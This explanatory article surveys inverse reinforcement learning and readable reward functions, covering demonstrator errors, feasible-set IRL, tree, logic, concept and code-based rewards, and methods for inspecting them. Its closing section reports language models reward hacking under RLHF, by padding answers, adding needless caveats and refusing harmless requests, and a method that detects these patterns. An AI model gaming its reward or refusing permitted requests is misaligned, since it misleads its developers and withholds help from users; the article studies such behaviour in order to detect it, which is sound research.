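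Researchers usually judge a machine learning model by how well it predicts, but a perfect predictor of human behaviour leads only to perfect imitation. To do better than a person, an agent needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't help identify them. Christiano therefore regards the model of mistakes as "the main affair". He doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, because people aren't rational agents with some noise added. He also thinks cognitive science may show that the question of which behaviours are mistakes has no well-defined answer.

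This supports Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, which also assumes the observer knows the complete policy. But the objection matters less when an agent only needs to match an expert, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance holds even if the learned weights are wrong, as long as the features are right. The objection matters when people want IOC to reveal their goals or to produce behaviour better than their own.

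### What people already assume about each other

To address this problem, Mindermann and Armstrong suggest building a small number of normative assumptions into the algorithm. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Since behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, people must share some assumptions of this kind.

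For example, an engineer could assume that the neighbour's statements about his own knowledge are true, and ask whether he has heard of route A. A list of high-level features is also a normative assumption, because it limits in advance what he could want.

Having several objectives makes it harder to tell a demonstrator's mistakes from their preferences, as the driver's trips along the river showed. Each objective an engineer adds gives the algorithm another way to explain a mistake as a preference, but if the engineer leaves out something the driver cares about, the algorithm can mistake that preference for an error. The assumptions people share are probably enough to decide clear cases, such as whether drivers want to crash, but they are less likely to show how much a particular driver values the view of the river.

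### Tasks that demonstrators do well

A simple model of people's mistakes may be good enough for tasks they do competently. Christiano accepts that IRL can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The taxi and Google Maps experiments fit this view, since noisy-choice models predicted drivers' routes better than travel time alone. Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann model gives "competent" a fairly exact meaning: in each state, the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other.

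With one agreed objective, an engineer can check whether demonstrators choose well by measuring, for example, how often drivers take the fastest road. This check doesn't work with several objectives, because the best action depends on the weights that the algorithm is supposed to find. So this reply applies to high-level tasks best when skilled people largely agree on the trade-offs, and it applies little when the demonstrators have no practice in the situation.

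### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the demonstrator model with one number per person. For each demonstrator $k$, somebody declares a limit $\epsilon^k$ on how much reward their policy $\pi_k$ loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps every reward $r$ under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits:

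$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon^k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $J_r$ is the suitably scaled total reward under $r$.

Suppose the driver's penalty is 1 point per minute and $s$ points per school, and an engineer assumes that her average penalty exceeds the best route's by at most 3 points. Her average penalty is $26 + 0.1s$, and the best route's is 25 or $20 + s$, whichever is less. The assumption holds if $s$ lies between about 3.3 and 20. Maximum entropy gave a single figure of 18, but this range better reflects what ten trips can show.

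The choice of limit is now the assumption about the demonstrator. The neighbour's trips average 26.5 minutes, so if he doesn't mind schools, he loses 6.5 points per trip by not knowing about A. A declared limit of 2 would imply that his penalty for a school is at least 4.5 points. A limit of 7 would allow any penalty from zero upwards.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it. They also bound how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward that remains. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low declared limit. The other requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that every badly wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit, but none of them has to be near-optimal.

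Both bounds assume that the declared limits are true. The second bound also requires some limits to be nearly exact, because a loose limit excludes very little. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument still applies to the method, because declaring that someone loses little is a normative assumption, and the method relies on it to rule out the anti-rational driver.

A constant reward also satisfies every limit, because all policies do equally well under it. The method therefore picks, from the rewards that satisfy the limits, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that the engineer assumes is much worse.

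In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Much like the neighbour, they ignored any shortcut they didn't know about. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. In the other, each knew a single, different shortcut. The table shows how much the optimal policy lost under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

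| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because none of its demonstrators came close to knowing the best routes. Maximum entropy hardly improved, since it fitted the reward to what most demonstrators did, and most of them ignored any given shortcut.

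Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The reward learned from all five scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75.2% of the time. Rewards learned with maximum entropy did so 32.3% of the time on average across different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

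These demonstrators lacked knowledge, but they all had the same goal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That check requires another way to recognise good performance, which is hard to find when the goal itself is uncertain.

Assuming that demonstrators share a reward is a bigger obstacle for tasks with several objectives. The driver's husband averages 23.5 minutes and 0.6 schools per trip. With the same limit of 3 points, his penalty for a school lies between 1.25 and 7.5. Only values from about 3.3 to 7.5 satisfy both people's limits, which excludes the 18 that her trips suggested. The method would treat their disagreement as evidence about a single preference, so the narrower range would look like a better estimate of it.

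## Forms of reward that a person can read

The seventh premise is that a learned reward can take a readable form and still account for the demonstrations about as well as an unreadable one would. Researchers use the word "interpretable" for weighted sums, trees, formulas and programs alike, so it needs a stricter meaning. Here, a reward counts as interpretable to the extent that a person who reads it can do three things:

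- state what it rewards
- predict which of two outcomes it ranks higher, without running it
- change one part of it and know what effect the change will have.

The driver's reward of −0.139 per minute and −2.485 per school allows all three. It favours short trips that avoid schools. It ranks a 30-minute trip that passes no schools above a 15-minute trip that passes one. If an engineer doubles the weight on schools, the car will take a detour of up to 36 minutes to avoid one, instead of 18.

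A readable reward is different from a readable policy. Anyone can follow "left at the church, then right at the bridge" without knowing whether the driver is avoiding a school or a hill. Conversely, a car's reward can have just two weights while its policy is a neural network that nobody can read. Knowing which objective is in control doesn't make the reward readable. The Pac-Man agent shows which policy is choosing its moves, and MORAL's weights show how much each expert counts, but the rewards that MORAL combines are neural networks.

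### A few weights on named features

A weighted sum of a few features is the easiest form to read, but each feature adds the same amount whatever the others are. If the driver avoids the school in term time but drives past it freely during the holidays, no single weight on schools describes both habits. An engineer can add a third feature that equals 1 only when a trip passes a school in term time, and three weights are still easy to read. The reward becomes hard to read when a method adds every such combination.

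Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward for a chatbot's responses from expert demonstrations. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight features. These include its length, the share of it that falls under each of several topics, and scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns. A logistic classifier then learns to tell the expert's responses from the chatbot's own. If $z$ is the list of features and $P_2(z)$ contains the features, their squares and their pairwise products, the classifier and the reward are

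$$D(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot P_2(z) + b)}}, \qquad r = \log D(z).$$

Eight features, eight squares and 28 products make 44 weights. A person can still list everything the reward depends on. But the effect of one more point of harmlessness now depends on the current harmlessness score and on the seven other features, so it is hard to predict what changing one weight will do.

Wiliński and colleagues tested PARED on a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B, with 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or for children. They learned a separate reward for each audience. The table shows how often each trained version beat the original chatbot, as judged by another language model, with ties excluded. The version trained only with supervised learning on the demonstrations, a form of cloning, won 79.0% of the time.

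| Method | Starting from the original chatbot | Starting after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot to prefer the expert's responses to its own, without a separate reward. PARED clearly outperforms it when training starts from the original chatbot. After supervised training, PARED's lead is small and the two margins of error overlap. PARED's lead over equal weights is larger at that stage, which suggests that the demonstrations contain useful information about how to combine the features. None of the other methods learns a separate neural reward, though, so the table doesn't show how much performance is lost by keeping the reward readable.

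PARED's weights are also easy to misread because they change during training. The classifier compares the expert's responses with the chatbot's recent ones, so once the chatbot writes responses of the right length, the weight on length may shrink even if the expert cares about length as much as before. Christiano's point about classifiers applies here too, since the weights describe how the expert differs from the chatbot rather than what the expert values. Wiliński and colleagues reduce this effect by giving the initial data half the total weight each time they refit the classifier.

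### Decision trees

A decision tree can represent the driver's exception for holidays directly. The tree first splits the minutes of a trip by whether there is a school on the street. Each minute on a street without a school gets a reward of −1. The tree then splits the remaining minutes by whether it is term time, and each gets −19 in term and −1 in the holidays.

Suppose route A takes 20 minutes, one of them on the school street, and route B takes 25 minutes. Route A's total reward is −38 in term and −20 in the holidays, while route B's is always −25, so the car takes B in term and A in the holidays. If an engineer changes the reward for a minute on the school street in term from −19 to −5, route A's total in term rises to −24 and the car takes A all year.

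Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn such trees from people's comparisons of trajectories instead of from demonstrations. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Show a person pairs of trajectories and ask which of each pair is better.
2. Find the total score for each trajectory that best fits the answers.
3. Divide each total evenly among the trajectory's time steps.
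4. Grow the tree by repeatedly splitting a group of states in two. Each split compares one variable with a threshold, and the method picks the split that most reduces the squared error in the scores.
5. Prune the tree back to the number of leaves $m$ that minimises the error in predicting the person's answers plus a penalty $\alpha m$.

The penalty sets a price on readability, since a larger $\alpha$ gives a smaller tree that fits the answers less closely.

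Bewley and Lecue used about 600 comparisons per task, which would take a person roughly an hour. When a program answered according to the true reward, agents trained on the tree matched agents trained on the true reward in two of four simulated tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With answers from 62 people, the method did nearly as well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but it failed to produce the intended behaviour in a maze and in a task of driving a car to a goal.

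A person who knew the task could see what had gone wrong by reading the branches of the car's tree. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for being close to the goal. But it also penalised the car for leaving a narrow strip straight ahead of its starting position, and inside the strip it rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so in most successful runs in the data the goal happened to lie in that direction and the car drove straight to it. Dividing each score evenly over time then credited staying in the strip, which only accompanied success.

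Trees seem to lose little accuracy when their inputs are meaningful. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found an improved version "broadly competitive with neural networks" on difficult tasks with many variables. Learning from images is harder. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) proposes trees that learn from pixels by gradient descent, as neural networks do, without hand-made features. The method in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) avoids gradient descent because the resulting trees test several variables at every branch, which makes them far harder to read. With pixels as input, a person would need other tools to work out what each branch detects.

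### Temporal logic

Some goals depend on what has already happened, but an ordinary reward depends only on the current step. In a blog post, *AI Ethics* (2017), Daniel Kasenberg gives the example of rent. Whether someone ought to pay it depends on whether they have already paid this month. An engineer could add "has paid this month" to the state, but a learner that only watches people pay rent cannot know in advance which facts about the past to add.

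Linear temporal logic can express such goals. Its formulas combine plain statements with operators for time, such as $\mathsf{G}$ (always), $\mathsf{F}$ (at some point), $\mathsf{X}$ (at the next step) and $\mathsf{U}$ (until). The driver's rule becomes $\mathsf{G}(\text{term} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{school})$, or "in term time, never be on a school street".

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer formulas like this from demonstrations. They measure how badly a trajectory $\tau$ breaks a formula $\varphi$ by the time steps that one would have to delete to make the formula true:

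$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N:\; \tau \setminus N \,\models\, \varphi} \;\sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t.$$

Here $N$ is the set of deleted steps, and later steps count for less. Without discounting, a term-time trip with two minutes on a school street has a violation cost of 2. A formula explains the demonstrations well if the demonstrator's violation cost is much lower than that of an agent acting at random. The method searches for formulas by genetic programming, which combines and alters candidates over many generations. It keeps the formulas that no other candidate beats on both fit and length, measured in symbols.

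In one test, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the method used only the states she reached, 18 of 20 runs produced a formula that can never be true. That formula fitted exactly as well as the right one, "always be in the good state", because she had almost never succeeded. All 20 runs found the right formula when the method also used her actions.

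The other test used a vacuum-cleaning robot with a limited battery. The intended formula was "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but the search found "the room is always clean" and "the room is always clean at some later point". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these describe the behaviour better, since they are shorter and lead to the same actions. Yet the room never became clean in the demonstrations, so "the room is always clean" makes sense only as a target that the robot should miss by as little as possible. It would puzzle a person who took it as a description.

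Formulas are therefore easy to put into words but less useful for comparing imperfect outcomes. The driver's rule has no figure like the 18 minutes, so it can't be used to judge whether a very long detour is worthwhile. The search also took about nine hours for the vacuum cleaner task, which had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that ordinary IRL could recover a reward for both of their tasks, and would probably do it faster.

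In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), the user writes the formulas, and the rest of the reward comes from the demonstrations. Signal temporal logic adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic, so the method can measure how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule. For a robot on a grid, the user might require it to avoid obstacles, reach the goal, and do so quickly. The method gives a formula less weight the more formulas the robot has to satisfy before it. In this example, the user's ordering, not the demonstrations, sets the weights at about 67%, 24% and 9%.

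The method scores each demonstration by how well it satisfies the formulas. It assigns a good demonstration's score to the states visited, but if a demonstration breaks a strict rule, it adds a penalty only where the rule was broken. Puranic and colleagues compared the number of demonstrations used by this method and by maximum causal entropy IRL.

| Task | Signal temporal logic | Maximum causal entropy IRL |
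|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 3 | 70 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 5 | 150 |
| Frozen lake, 8-by-8 grid | 5 | 800 |

The difference is large, but the formulas already specified that the robot should reach the goal and avoid the obstacles, which the IRL method had to learn. The user wrote the readable part of the goal, while the method learns a number for each square of the grid. The method is useful when people can write down most of the goal, but IOC is mainly for tasks where they can't.

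### Concept bottlenecks

Helpfulness is hard to define by a threshold or a formula. A concept bottleneck model handles such concepts by splitting the reward into two stages. A neural network first scores each response on a fixed list of named concepts, and the reward then depends only on those scores. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

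$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the score for concept $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, which another network chooses to suit the prompt. In a car, safety might count for more in rain than in sunshine.

The model learns from comparisons of responses, not from demonstrations. Each pair has a label for which response is better overall, and some pairs also have a label for which is better on a particular concept. In the experiments, a judge based on GPT-4o supplied the concept labels. Because labels cost money, the method selects those expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most. Its concept scores improved faster in accuracy than with randomly chosen labels, while it predicted overall preferences about equally well either way. The experiments compared ways of choosing labels, so they don't show whether an unrestricted neural reward would predict preferences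 better.

For a given prompt, a person can read the ten weights, see why one response scored higher than another, and work out the effect of changing a weight. But the weights may be quite different for the next prompt, and a person can't read the network that sets them. The concept scores also might not measure the concepts they are named after. When Laguna and colleagues used language models that had probably seen the test data during training, the scores for different concepts were strongly correlated, and extra concept labels didn't help.

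### Rewards written as code

A program can contain weights, branches and memory of earlier steps, so it can express everything that the other forms can. Programs are hard to learn by the usual methods because they have no gradient to follow. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write and revise the program instead. The method, developed at Apple, learns from demonstrations in three phases and needs neither a description of the task nor its true reward.

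1. **Writing.** The language model receives some expert demonstrations and writes a set of Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. It can also mark which of the expert's states complete the task, so that the others count as negative examples alongside the states that a random agent visits.
2. **Evolution.** GRACE scores every function, picks some to revise, with better ones more likely to be picked, and asks the language model to improve them. It keeps the best of the old and new functions and repeats this for up to 100 generations.
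3. **Practice.** An agent trains on the best function. The states it visits become new negative examples, which may expose loopholes in the reward, and the process returns to the second phase.

The score in the second phase, called fitness, comes from adversarial IRL. With $S_e$ for the expert's states and $S_n$ for the negative ones,

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}\left[\log D_r(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}\left[\log\left(1 - D_r(s)\right)\right],$$

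where $D_r$ is that method's discriminator, with $r(s)$ in place of $f_\theta(s,a)$.

Suppose there is one expert state and one negative state, and the agent's policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. A function that returns 2 for the expert state and −2 for the negative state has a fitness of −0.31. Swapping the two values lowers its fitness to −4.31.

Fitness measures how good a function is but doesn't show how to improve it. The mutation prompt, the message used to get a revision from the language model, provides that guidance. It contains the current code and examples the code got wrong, with the reward it gave at each step. The revision should fix these errors, still work when positions or instructions vary, and reuse existing helper functions. The language model returns a short explanation and the new code.

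For example, one task was to go to an object such as a red ball. An early version of the code gave full reward when the agent was within one square of the ball, or when the ball had disappeared from the grid. A later version gave full reward only when the ball was directly in front of the agent, and otherwise gave a small reward that grew as the agent came closer.

*CORE* (2026) describes a method similar to GRACE for agents that operate apps and websites. It translates each demonstrated action into a sentence, picks out the key steps and writes code that checks for them.

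### How well GRACE's rewards work

Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions. With eight demonstrations per task, the learned code gave every expert state a higher reward than every negative state, including on data held back from learning. Training an agent to do the task with such a reward is harder, and the table shows success rates for agents trained with the true reward, GAIL, or GRACE. Sapora and colleagues invented the last three tasks, so the language model can't have seen them during its training.

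| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open the door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pick up the object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Put an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

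GRACE can do better than the true reward because the true reward arrives only on success, while the learned code also rewards progress. GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every task, but part of its advantage may come from better inputs. GAIL's neural reward had to extract information from pictures of the grid, while GRACE's code received a table listing the type and colour of the object in each square.

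The results on the invented tasks are less encouraging. The agent could learn only one of them from the true reward, and on that task its success rate with GRACE's reward was less than half as high. On the sorting task, GRACE sometimes wrote a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that one suitable negative example would fix this, but somebody has to notice the error or let the agent practise until it reveals it.

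MuJoCo, a physics simulator, allows a fairer comparison with neural rewards. The tasks are to control simulated bodies, and the state is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The table shows average total reward. GRACE used either GPT-4o or the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, and needed about 2,000 language model calls per task.

| Body | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | Adversarial IRL, 200 demonstrations |
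|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE roughly matched or beat the neural methods on the first three bodies. On Humanoid, which has by far the longest list of numbers, GAIL scored 6,521 and GRACE with GPT-4o scored 5,809, about 11% less. The paper's claim that GRACE matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks is therefore too strong. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model can't interpret such long lists. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might narrow the gap.

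They also applied GRACE to the clock app on an Android phone, using 12 demonstrations of people setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks. The code read a text description of the screen. Agents trained on the learned rewards in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator. The paper gives their progress only as an average over the three tasks, so it is hard to judge how well each reward worked.

### What readability costs in accuracy

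Readable rewards seem to perform almost as well as neural networks when the inputs already mean something to people. In Google Maps, a neural network correctly predicted less than one percentage point more routes than a weighted sum. Trees were competitive with neural networks, and GRACE fell clearly behind only on Humanoid.

When a reward must be computed from raw inputs, restricting it to a readable form can mean failing the task entirely. The PR2 robot, for instance, usually poured almonds successfully with a neural cost function but never with a simpler one. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for rewards written as code. They give the example of a robot that must go to a cat, where it is hard to write a program that recognises the cat from pixels.

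They suggest letting the program call a ready-made image recogniser. The code might then reward the robot for being within a metre of whatever the recogniser labels a cat. A person can read that line and change the distance, but can't tell from it whether the robot will go to a toy cat. PARED's helpfulness score and the concept bottleneck have the same limitation. The seventh premise therefore holds for the part of the reward that combines concepts, as long as somebody or something else has supplied the concepts.

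### Reading the code that GRACE wrote

The learned reward for setting a timer is about 220 lines long. In plain words, it works like this:

- Read the requested time from the instruction.
- Find the time now entered in the timer.
- If the two match, give 100 points.
- Otherwise, give 0.2 points for having the timer tab open, plus up to 0.7 for the share of digits typed correctly so far.

Suppose the instruction is to set a timer for 5 minutes, which means typing 5, 0, 0 on the keypad. With the timer tab open, the reward is 0.43 after the first digit, 0.67 after the second and 100 after the third.

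A reader can see from the code that the agent earns the full 100 points before it presses start, which a success rate might hide. A comment in the code confirms that this is deliberate. It is correct if the task is only to enter the time. For somebody who wants the timer to ring, the reader could fix the reward by adding a condition that the timer is running.

Another flaw is much harder to see. The function that reads the instruction looks for digits and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none. If the user asks for "five minutes" in words, the agent gets full reward for setting a one-minute timer. The line responsible is clear, but a reader has to think of an instruction like this one to realise that it matters. Somebody who relied on the four-point summary would predict the wrong ranking here.

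The learned reward for Hopper is shorter, at under 40 lines, but harder to understand. It adds up bonuses and penalties for numbers called "feature 0", "feature 1" and so on, without indicating what they measure. Its comments are also misleading. They say there is a bonus when feature 0 is negative, because it usually is for the expert. But the code multiplies the negative number by 2 and adds the result, which lowers the reward. Together, the terms for feature 0 lower the reward by 2.5 points when its value is −1 and by only 2 when it is +1, the opposite of the ranking the comments suggest.

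A reward is therefore not interpretable just because it is written as code. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) makes the same criticism of Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes reward code from a task description. The paper says that the resulting code lacks interpretability and is not built from meaningful parts.

GRACE does develop some structure of this kind when it learns many tasks together. In BabyAI, it wrote many new helper functions in the first ten generations and then mostly reused them. For instance, it relied heavily on a function that summarises the agent's goals after the code was reorganised in generation 30. A shared library is quicker to read because a person has to understand each function only once. But editing it is riskier, since a change to the goal function affects every task that uses it.

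Readability also depends on the reader. The driver herself could check two weights, one on minutes and one on schools, but she would need a programmer to check 220 lines of Python. The programmer would do better to test the code as well as read it, for example by giving it the instruction "five minutes" and checking which timer earns the reward. The same test would reveal the same mistake in a neural reward, but the programmer could trace the mistake to a specific line only in the code.

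## Whether goals should be specified by interpretable learned rewards

A reader of GRACE's timer reward could see that the agent would collect full points before pressing start. People who favour readable rewards want checks like this to be a normal part of giving an agent its goal. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can show a goal, or recognise it when they see it, better than they can write it down.
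2. Reading a learned reward reveals errors that watching the agent would miss.
3. Somebody who finds an error in the reward can correct it.
4. The agent then pursues the corrected goal.

Suppose the makers of the driver's car now let it choose its speed as well as its route. The driver never breaks the speed limit, so her ten trips don't show how she would weigh a fast illegal trip against a slower legal one. The learned reward is still −0.139 per minute and −2.485 per school. On test drives a limiter holds the car to the legal speed, so nobody watching notices a problem. But a person who reads the reward can see that it penalises every minute and doesn't penalise speeding, so without the limiter the car would speed all the way to the shop.

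The reader still has to think of speeding, because a reward lists only what it contains.

### Showing a goal and stating it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) relies on a similar assumption, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is more plausible than the claim about demonstrations, since most airline passengers can recognise a smooth landing but few could demonstrate one.

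Booth (2024) begins *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* with the question of how well experts write rewards, and treats specifying, inspecting, modelling and revising an agent's behaviour as separate problems. A person may be good at some of these and bad at others.

The study of coffee-carrying by Merker and colleagues suggests that people sometimes find a goal easier to state than to show. Before each condition, the researchers reminded participants of the robot's four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. Yet when the robot asked for new demonstrations without naming a feature, they made the learned reward slightly worse. One participant who preferred having the feature named said this avoided "trying to do several things at once".

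Demonstrations have a clearer advantage for specifying the objectives' weights, which people find hard to put into numbers. The claim that people are better at showing goals than writing them is therefore more convincing for the weights than for the list of objectives.

### What reading a reward can reveal

When an agent fails a test, either the reward or the training was at fault, and the agent's behaviour often doesn't show which. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give this as one reason to inspect the reward directly. They also expect goals to stay simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve them. Their example, from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a visitor to an unfamiliar city who can't predict which turns a friend will take but can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

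In their main experiment, an agent moved around a small grid towards a goal block, which appeared at random in one of two opposite corners. The true reward was 1 for reaching and covering the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this reward from two images, taken before and after each move. They then computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the predicted reward.

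The network relied almost entirely on the image from after the move. This was odd because an agent standing on the block hides it, so only the earlier image shows where the block was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible. They tested this with handmade images. With no block anywhere, the network gave nearly 1 when the right answer was 0. With two blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave nearly 0 when the right answer was 1.

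Watching the agent would not have exposed this flaw in the learned reward. Even on a grid with two goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and never reach a goal.

The experiment supports the claim that inspection can find hidden errors, but it also shows that inspection raises false alarms, because the agent still behaved well on the two-block grid even though the network's outputs there were badly wrong. Saliency maps do not distinguish changes in output that affect the best behaviour from those that do not. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but swapping the rewards of the two best states can change it completely.

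Two Atari games show how hard it is to judge a reward by the features it uses. In Seaquest, the reward network relied mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead, as a person would hope. The table shows the scores of agents trained on each reward.

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
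|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Hiding the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but the agent trained on it still came closer to matching the agent trained on the game's true reward than either Breakout agent did.

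All these networks learned from the correct reward for each move, which should be easier than learning from human demonstrations. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create "a false sense of security", because the methods can reveal some problems but may miss others.

### How well people understand what they read

A person may know every weight in a reward and still be unable to work out what the agent will do. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore proposed testing understanding in four ways. Participants describe the robot's reasons in their own words, pick out and weight the relevant features from a list, choose the better of several trajectories, and demonstrate the trajectory they think the reward favours most. The score for the demonstration is

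$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)},$$

where $\xi^*$ is the best trajectory and $\xi^H$ is the participant's. If the best trajectory earns 10 points and theirs earns 8, they score 0.8. This test matters most here, since it measures whether somebody can get from the reward to the behaviour.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments comparing ways to explain a robot's reward to people. Showing them the reward's features and weights directly was effective at every level of complexity, though more features meant poorer understanding and a higher workload. The next most effective method was to show an abstraction of the reward, which can combine several features into one. Abstractions also went with a lower workload when rewards were complex. Sanneman and Shah had predicted that showing the features and weights would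 work best for simple rewards, and that showing the robot's behaviour would work best for complex ones.

These results favour rewards built from a few high-level concepts, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) points out that the results apply only to weighted sums. It proposes explaining a reward of any form after training instead, because requiring a readable form can harm performance.

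Explanations of other kinds have had mixed success. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 124 non-experts saw an agent play a simple strategy game. Some explanations used saliency maps, and others used bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected. The researchers concluded that people needed both.

Merker and colleagues made the most direct comparison between watching a robot and hearing about its reward. Hearing the neglected feature's name directed people's attention better, but some still preferred watching. One said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from an abstract description.

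### Reading the goals of a language model

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a neural reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to raise its score without giving better answers, for example by padding them.

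Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what such training rewarded. They need only responses from the model before training, $\pi_0$, and after it, $\pi_E$. In the maximum entropy model, with the reward on a suitable scale, the reward for response $\tau$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \log Z(x).$$

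A response that training made three times as likely gets a reward about 1.1 points higher than one whose probability stayed the same. To avoid computing $Z$, the researchers train a network to pick out the trained model's response from among four from the earlier model. They use the network's scores as the reward.

This reward is still an unreadable network. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites its internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which turns the reward into a weighted sum of features. To find the features behind a kind of hacking, the method uses known examples of hacked responses and flags any feature whose contribution to the reward on them is positive and at least two standard deviations above usual. GPT-4o then describes each flagged feature from the passages that activate it most. For padded responses, the method flagged 22 features,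 which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and long lists.

Beigi and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with reward models they already knew. The rank correlation between the reconstructed reward and the real one ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The next table shows how well three scores separated hacked responses from ordinary ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

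| Kind of hacking | Training reward | Simple rule for this kind | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an artificial reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding responses | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

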